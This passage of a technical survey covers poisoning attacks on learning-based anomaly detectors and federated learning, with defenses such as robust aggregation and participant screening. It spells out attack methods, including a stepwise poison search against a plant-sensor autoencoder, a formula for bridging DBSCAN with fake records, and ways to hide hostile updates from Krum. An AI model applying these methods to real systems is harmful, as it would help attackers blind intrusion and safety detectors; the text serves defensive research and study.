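In a frog-boiling attack, the attacker reports a position slightly offset from the true one and increases the offset by the same small amount each time a victim asks. Every report passes the filters and becomes part of the history they compare the next report with. The attacker pulls only some computers towards a distant position, because shifting the whole network equally would leave the distances unchanged and do no harm. Once the victims have moved far enough, the filters on the other computers start to reject their honest reports, which helps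 to isolate them.

The researchers ran the attack on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network with about 400 usable computers. They measured the median relative error of the predicted delays.

| Situation | Median relative error |
|---|---|
| Filters, no attackers | 0.11 |
| No filters, 11% of computers report random positions | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Filters, 5% of computers frog-boil, after 2 hours | 0.28 |
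| Filters, 5% of computers frog-boil, after 14 hours | 0.57 |

Frog-boiling did more damage to the defended system than twice as many crude attackers did to the undefended one. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, attackers with a 5% share of the data should move a center by only about 5% of the radius. In their model, clean records always pull the center back to the same place, but here the victims also learn from each other, so part of that pull shifts as they drift. An attacker's pull on a victim can also grow as the attacker reports positions farther away.

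Another defense predicts each peer's reports with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. Chan-Tin and colleagues did not test frog-boiling against this defense, but they expect it to work there too, because the filter also accepts any report within a threshold and then learns from it.

### One sensor in an industrial plant

In an industrial plant, an attacker may control every reading from the sensor he plans to falsify. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) modeled an attacker who controls one sensor and has full knowledge of the detector, an autoencoder that keeps retraining on readings that raised no alarm. The plant's controller receives the same false readings as the detector, so the poison can also disturb the plant.

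Their simpler method moves step by step from normal readings towards the planned attack:

1. Take the last accepted poison and move it halfway towards the attack.
2. Retrain a copy of the detector with it. If this raises an alarm, try a smaller step.
3. Otherwise keep the poison, and check whether the detector now accepts the attack itself. If it does not, repeat.

They tried this on seven sensor attacks modeled on the SWaT water-treatment data. When the detector processed sequences of two readings, all seven attacks succeeded, with between 1 and 11 poisoned samples. With sequences of 10 to 30 readings, six succeeded, but one of them needed up to 39 samples. Each sample contains readings from at least one full cycle of the plant, so even a few samples are a substantial amount of data. Kravchik and Shabtai had failed in 2020 to make retrained autoencoders accept large attacks, so the search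 method matters.

A real plant reacts to poison, which data recorded in advance cannot do, so Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, whose controllers correct disturbances. The attacker needed one extra model to predict how the other sensors would respond and another to predict when the interference would shut the plant down. With both models, all four attacks worked after 4 to 11 poisoned samples. Three raised no alarms. The fourth raised 71 alarms, down from 349, but only just before the shutdown, when it was too late to help.

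The countermeasures slowed the attacker down but had different drawbacks. Halving the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 defeated some attacks, and on SWaT it could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. Lengthening the sequences from 1 reading to 40 reduced the average F1 from 0.846 to 0.824. Combining a short-sequence detector with a long-sequence one worked best in a test on artificial signals, where the strongest attack needed 62 poisoned samples, compared with 8 and 5 for the separate detectors. The attack still succeeded, but the original training set was only as long as ten samples, so 62 is far beyond any breakdown point.

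Keeping the attacker uncertain about the model helped more. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, a different type of neural network. But it reduced that network's prediction errors on the attack by a similar amount, so an attacker who aimed for a slightly larger reduction might have succeeded. An operator who relies on this defense has to keep the choice of model secret.

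### How few records are enough

Bhargava (2019), in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, treats the number of poisoned records as a measure of risk. Her example is a credit card thief who wants to make one large purchase. Splitting it into small purchases would avoid an alarm but defeat the purpose, so he would rather add fake transactions that make a large purchase look normal.

Her thesis estimates the smallest number of such records that would hide an unknown attack from three detectors: DBSCAN, the local outlier factor and the one-class SVM. She checked the estimates against real anomalies in datasets that included network connections, credit card transactions and thyroid measurements. A related poster by Bhargava and Clifton, *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, assumes the attacker knows the training algorithm and at least something about the training set,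 such as its distribution.

DBSCAN shows why the number can be small. It counts a record as normal if it lies within a distance e of a record that has at least m neighbors within that same distance. An attacker can build a bridge of fake records from the edge of the normal data to his planned attack. Each stretch of length 2e has to contain about m of them, so a gap of length L takes roughly

m · L/(2e)

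records. With m = 100 and a gap of 5e, that is 250, whether the training set has a thousand records or a million. With the same m, the 45 poisoned traces in the earlier test of DBSCAN as a filter would not quite have bridged a gap of one e.

Collecting more data does not help against this attack if m and e stay the same, nor does it help against the few copies that defeat a nearest-neighbor score. It does help a one-class SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel, because a compact cluster of poison must make up a certain share of the training set to get through.

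Bhargava also tried to detect attacks in progress from the gradual change that poison causes in the model. She succeeded, but detecting the attacks made the anomaly detectors perform worse.

### Limiting the attacker's influence

A defense needs more than the training data to settle the question. The most direct option is to limit how much of the training data any one source can supply. Kloft and Laskov's simulations support this for a centroid detector, with results that differed sharply between an attacker supplying 14% of the traffic and one supplying 16%. The limit only works if an attacker cannot pose as many sources, and Chan-Tin and colleagues point out that this is often easy in peer-to-peer networks. The limit fails completely for a corrupted sensor, which supplies all of its own readings. Duplicate sensors may not help either, because they usually share a location and a supplier.

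Slower updates mainly delay an attack. In the centroid model, a larger window n increases the time it takes to approach the limit of ν/(1 − ν) but does not change the limit. The Fraunhofer institute recorded about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker who supplied 20% of them could hide the most distant exploit in under three hours with a window of 1,000 records, and in about 11 days with a window of 100,000. The larger window would slow the detector's adaptation to legitimate changes just as much. Kloft and Laskov recommend a large window as a compromise, but their experiments did not measure this slowdown.

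Trusted reference data can help much more, because they provide evidence for one explanation over the other. For a single normally distributed measurement, 51 clean records estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, which equals the smallest worst-case error achievable with unlimited data containing 10% poison. Covering the tail takes a larger sample. A legitimate activity that makes up 1% of traffic has a 60% chance of being absent from 51 records, and it takes about 300 records to have a 95% chance of including it.

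The reference data also have to stay clean and current. The Kalman filter defense's designers estimated that about 10% of the computers in a network would have to be trusted to resist attackers who report random positions. The frog-boiling study did not test whether that would be enough against small, consistent lies.

Finally, an operator can limit how far the model may move from a trusted starting point before someone has to inspect it. A cap of 0.05 radii would have kept all 20 exploits outside the centroid detector's sphere, whatever share of the traffic the attacker controlled. But that cap leaves little room for legitimate change, because estimating the center from 1,000 clean records could by itself cause an error of up to about 0.03 radii. Kloft and Laskov tested a cap on false alarms rather than displacement, so it is unclear how often a displacement cap would interrupt a detector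 on a busy site.

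## Combining models from participants who may be hostile

Federated learning lets organizations train a shared model when they cannot or will not pool their training data. Each participant computes an update to the model from its own data and sends only the update to a central server, which combines the updates. The contamination fraction ε is then the fraction of participants who are hostile, rather than the fraction of records that are poisoned. If two of ten participants are hostile, ε is 20%, however many records they hold.

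### Why averaging fails

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model parameters x to all n participants.
2. Participant i computes an update Vᵢ, usually a gradient. This is a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the model's error on the participant's data rises fastest.
3. The server combines the updates with a rule F and moves the model the other way: x ← x − γ·F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γ is the step size.

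The usual method is to average the participants' updates, but the average has the same weakness here as in a single dataset. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) shows that one hostile participant who knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector U by sending nU minus the sum of the others, where n is the number of participants. Computer scientists call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

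A more cautious approach is for the server to pick the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one hostile participant but not two. With two, one can send an update extreme enough to move the average far from the honest updates, and the other can send exactly that average, which always has the smallest total.

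### Four robust rules

Byzantine-robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a minority cannot control. Let f be the number of hostile participants.

- **Coordinatewise median.** For each parameter, take the median of the n values. It tolerates any f below n/2.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, discard the highest and lowest share β of the values and average the rest. It tolerates a hostile share of up to β, which must be below one half.
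- **Geometric median.** Find the point with the smallest total distance (not squared) to all updates. It also tolerates any f below n/2.
- **Krum.** For each update, add up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, and select the update with the lowest total. It requires n > 2f + 2.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and eight honest participants send the values (0.6, 1.1), (0.8, 0.8), (0.9, 1.2), (1.0, 0.9), (1.1, 1.1), (1.1, 0.7), (1.2, 1.3) and (1.3, 0.9). Their average is (1, 1). Two hostile participants send (−17, −17) and (−1, −1).

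| Rule | Result | Hostile participants tolerated out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (−1.00, −1.00) | 0 |
| Smallest total squared distance | (−1.00, −1.00) | 1 |
| Coordinatewise median | (0.95, 0.90) | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 20% | (0.92, 0.92) | 2 |
| Geometric median | (0.98, 0.91) | 4 |
| Krum, f = 2 | (1.00, 0.90) | 3 |

The average moves the model in the wrong direction, while the four robust rules stay close to (1, 1). Krum works because it ignores distant updates. The update it selects has a total squared distance of 0.54 to its six nearest neighbors, compared with about 46 for the hostile update at (−1, −1).

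These rules draw on both robust statistics and research on computers that must reach agreement despite faults. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which analyzes the coordinatewise median and the trimmed mean, cites Huber's robust statistics and an older technique called median of means, which splits a dataset into parts, computes an estimate from each and takes the median. Blanchard and colleagues instead cite the research on agreement despite faults, though they remark that part of their proof resembles the argument for the median. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) connects the field's results to the work of Huber, Donoho and Rousseeuw.

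### What the proofs require

Yin and colleagues assume that m participants hold n records each, all drawn from the same distribution, and that a share α of the participants is hostile. For a well-behaved (strongly convex) loss, the trimmed mean's error is then of order

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

leaving out logarithms and the number of parameters. No rule can improve on this order. The term α/√n shrinks as participants collect more data, because honest updates then agree more closely and leave less room for a hostile one. The median adds a term of order 1/n, but it does not need to know α.

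The experiment used 60,000 images of handwritten digits, divided among 40 simulated machines. Two of the machines, or 5%, trained on false labels, with each correct label y replaced by 9 − y.

| Rule | Hostile share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 88.0% |
| Average | 5% | 76.8% |
| Median | 5% | 87.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 5% | 86.9% |

The robust rules recovered almost all of the loss. But the images were assigned to machines at random, so the honest machines had very similar data. The false labels were also not chosen to defeat either rule.

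The theorems apply to fewer systems than the tolerances suggest. The median's theorem requires well over four times as many participants as the model has parameters, which rules out most neural networks. Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be longer than η times the typical distance between an honest update and that gradient, where η is 6 for ten participants, two of them hostile. Gradients shrink as training approaches a solution, so this condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small.

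### Hiding in many dimensions

A model with a million parameters leaves far more room for a hostile update than one with two. Suppose each honest value differs from the true one by independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. With d parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2d, but the squared distance from the exact center to each honest update is only about d. An update at the center would therefore look better than any honest one, and an attacker can move its update away from the center until its squared distance from the honest updates is also about 2d.

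Let both hostile participants send the same update, at a squared distance of s² from the center. Six neighbors count towards a Krum score when n = 10 and f = 2. For the hostile update they are its twin, at distance zero, and five honest updates, for a total of about 5(d + s²). An honest update has a total of about 12d once s² exceeds d. The hostile update therefore wins as long as

s² < 1.4d

The attacker could put all of this into one parameter, moving it by up to about 1,180 standard deviations when d is a million. El Mhamdi and colleagues identified this kind of weakness in distance-based rules in 2018 and proposed a rule called Bulyan. It uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then trims the values of each parameter within the group, which removes a value that far out. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 participants to withstand f hostile ones, according to *Combining Differential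 Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), so ten participants are one too few to withstand two hostile ones.

The attacker could also spread the same distance evenly, moving every parameter by up to 1.18 standard deviations, so that no single value is unusual. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), by Baruch and colleagues, uses this idea. Its attackers estimate the mean and spread of each parameter from the few participants they control, then send values slightly off the mean. The attack worked against the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Krum selects a single participant's update, so only one participant has to send the bad update.

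In the same setting, two hostile participants can shift the coordinatewise median by an average of 0.31 standard deviations per parameter and the 20% trimmed mean by 0.38. The total error again grows with √d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) avoids this growth with estimators that, like spectral filtering, control the error in all directions at once.

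A shift of 0.31 would hardly matter in a single round, because an average of eight honest updates ordinarily has an error of 0.35. But over 100 rounds, independent errors largely cancel, leaving about 0.035 per round, while the attacker can shift the average in the same direction every time.

### When honest participants differ

Honest participants rarely have identical data. A hospital's network traffic differs from a bank's, and collecting more of each will not make their updates agree. *Cronus* (2019) points out that Krum assumes honest updates lie close together. Among ten participants, a rule that can withstand any two hostile ones must also be able to ignore most of what two honest ones with unusual equipment contribute.

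Bareilles and colleagues measure this with a robustness coefficient κ\*. It is the largest possible value of

(squared distance from the rule's output to the honest average) / (average squared distance of honest updates from that average)

They prove that κ\* is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. With two hostile participants out of ten, this bound is ⅓, so in the worst case the error is at least 58% of the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average. The server cannot identify the eight honest participants, a problem that also arises with poison that mimics normal data.

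### Momentum, bucketing and clipping

Three later repairs change the updates before or while the server combines them.

With momentum, each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients. If the newest gradient gets a weight of 10% each time, independent noise falls to about 23% of its former size, which makes it much harder for a hostile participant to pass off a harmful update as noise. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) combines momentum with robust rules. However, momentum does not average out lasting differences between honest participants.

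Bucketing averages random groups of updates and applies a robust rule to the group averages, which differ less than the original updates. However, it can also raise the hostile share. If ten updates are averaged in pairs, two hostile participants can spoil two of the five averages, which raises the hostile share from 20% to 40%. A median still works at that level, but Krum would need at least seven averages to tolerate two hostile ones. Yin and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier method that groups machines and fails if every group contains a hostile one.

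A related method, nearest-neighbor mixing, replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. In the two-parameter example, all eight honest updates become exactly (1, 1), and so does the median. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) introduced the method for settings where participants' data differ.

Clipping shortens any update that lies too far from a reference point, such as the previous round's result. If the reference in the example is (0, 0) and the limit is 2, the update at (−17, −17) shrinks to (−1.41, −1.41) and the plain average becomes (0.56, 0.56). The average points in the right direction again, but it is only about half as long as it should be. Clipping limits each participant's influence but does not remove a small bias that stays within the limit.

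### The rules in 2026

Many practitioners now prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of using only one. In the two-parameter example, MultiKrum with m = 8 returns exactly (1, 1). Blanchard and colleagues left open whether choosing all m updates from one set of scores was provably safe. Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* had already proved a related property for essentially the same rule.

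For two hostile participants out of ten, the bounds put κ\* between 1.0 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum with m = 8. The ranges overlap, so the proofs do not show which rule is safer in this case. The preference for MultiKrum is based mainly on experiments, several of which found it more robust and faster to train.

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) compared several rules side by side and found that the median and the trimmed mean, though older and simpler, sometimes beat MultiKrum and Bulyan, because those two depend heavily on a correct guess of f, the number of hostile participants. When Bulyan assumed one hostile participant and there were more, it did no better against random updates than no defense.

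Bareilles and colleagues also cite work suggesting that, in some settings, attacks through updates are equivalent to attacks through poisoned records. A participant may therefore not need to break the protocol to do this kind of damage, which makes the rules relevant to any detector that learns from many contributors.

### F-Secure's process-launch detector

The security company F-Secure tested several of these defenses on an anomaly detector that learns from customers' computers. The study was part of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and data analytics. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) report it in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*.

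The detector watches which programs start which others. As Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, explains, Microsoft Word often starts other programs and the Windows command prompt is often started by them, but Word starting the command prompt is a strong sign of an attack through a malicious document. The score for program A starting program B is roughly

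(launches of B by A × all launches) / (launches by A × launches of B)

A low score means that two common programs form a rare pair. Suppose that out of 10 million launches, Word made 100,000 and 50,000 started the command prompt. Word would be expected to start the command prompt 500 times by chance. If it did so only once, the score is 1/500, or 0.002. If a hostile computer reports 5,000 more of these launches, the score rises to 8.7 and the pair looks ordinary.

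Each computer sends its counts to a server, which normally adds them up. The server then sorts pairs into ten categories. Category 1 contains the most ordinary 90% of the score distribution, and each later category covers a rarer part of the tail.

Marchal and colleagues simulated attacks using real counts from 3,149 computers on September 16, 2020. They chose five rare pairs, each reported by only one to five computers. The attacker knew the previous day's model and used it to calculate how many false launches to add. The table shows how many of the five pairs ended up in categories 1 to 3. The last column shows how far common pairs moved on average when the server changed its rule and nobody attacked.

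| Rule | One hostile computer | Five hostile computers | Average change of category without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Equal total weight per computer, plus 10% trimming | 5 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% | 5 | 5 | not tested |
| Trimmed mean, 30% | 2 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Trimmed mean, 50% | 0 | 4 | 1.13 |
| Median | 0 | 4 | 0.92 |

Five hostile computers, 0.16% of the total, defeated every rule on at least four of the five pairs. With ten, or 0.32%, neither the median nor the 50% trimmed mean protected any of the pairs. This is consistent with the median's breakdown point of one half, because the server computed each median only over the computers that had reported the pair. If three honest computers report a pair, four hostile ones are enough for a majority. The server left out the other computers because a median over all 3,149 would have been zero for almost every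 pair.

A different attack left the chosen pair alone and added many other rare launches, which lowered the thresholds between categories. With one hostile computer, it typically moved a pair from category 6 to category 4. None of the robust rules fully prevented this, because the hostile computer was often the only one reporting the pairs it added.

The robust rules also changed the detector a great deal when there was no attack, moving some pairs by as many as five categories. The study did not count how many real intrusions each version would have missed, so it did not directly measure lost accuracy. But F-Secure had tuned the original model to find malicious launches, so changes this large would probably make it less accurate.

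### Screening computers with an MCD detector

The researchers' own defense rejected suspicious computers before adding up the counts. They described each computer's counts with 18 features. For each of categories 2 to 10, one feature was the share of the computer's launches that fell in the category, and the other was the share of the most frequent pair there. They then trained Elliptic Envelope, the MCD-based detector, on earlier data that they presumed clean, and used it to flag whole participants instead of single records.

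The screen found all 1,000 poisoned models in every large test with a single attacker. When the attack was spread over 5 to 50 computers, it missed only one poisoned model, in one of the 50-computer tests. It changed the categories by an average of 0.14. AUROR, a clustering method tested for comparison, found 7 of the 50 poisoned models in one test and 8 of 50 in another.

These results depend partly on a setting that controls how much of the training data the screen treats as outliers. At 5%, the setting used against the attack on chosen pairs, the screen rejected 6.1% of honest models. At 0.1%, it rejected only 0.1% of them. In a smaller test at that lower setting, however, it missed 23 of 4,500 poisoned models, and one missed model can be enough for a single attacker to succeed.

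The researchers also designed the features around the attacks they then tested, and none of the simulated attackers adapted to the screen. For example, the researchers did not test whether an attacker could escape by reporting millions of ordinary launches along with the false ones, which might work because every feature is a share of the computer's own total.

### Three months of customer data

From July 5 to October 5, 2020, the team ran the screen on an experimental version of the system that received counts from more than 40,000 computers a day. They used the 0.1% setting and did not retrain the screen. It rejected between 0.05% and 0.2% of the computers each day, with no trend, although the share fluctuated more during the summer holidays.

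The team investigated 20 computers that the screen rejected repeatedly. Five were servers running maintenance tasks, four ran rare but legitimate software, and six had newly installed the monitoring software or were installing, updating or repairing other programs. Two were undergoing authorized penetration tests, one belonged to someone doing unusual work such as malware analysis, one was malfunctioning, and only one showed nothing unusual.

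The study's strongest findings come from real customers' data, which showed this variety among honest participants and showed that most program pairs appear on fewer than ten of the 3,149 computers. Simulations that randomly split one dataset among participants could not have revealed either fact. The study's evidence about attackers is weaker because the team had no examples of real poisoning and had to invent the attacks.

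Rejecting the servers also has a drawback, since the shared model may later raise alarms at their normal activity. Marchal and colleagues suggest a list of exceptions or a separate model for servers. A separate model would fit servers better, but for pairs that only a few servers ever report, an attacker would still need only a few computers of his own. The researchers note that he could get them by buying licenses.
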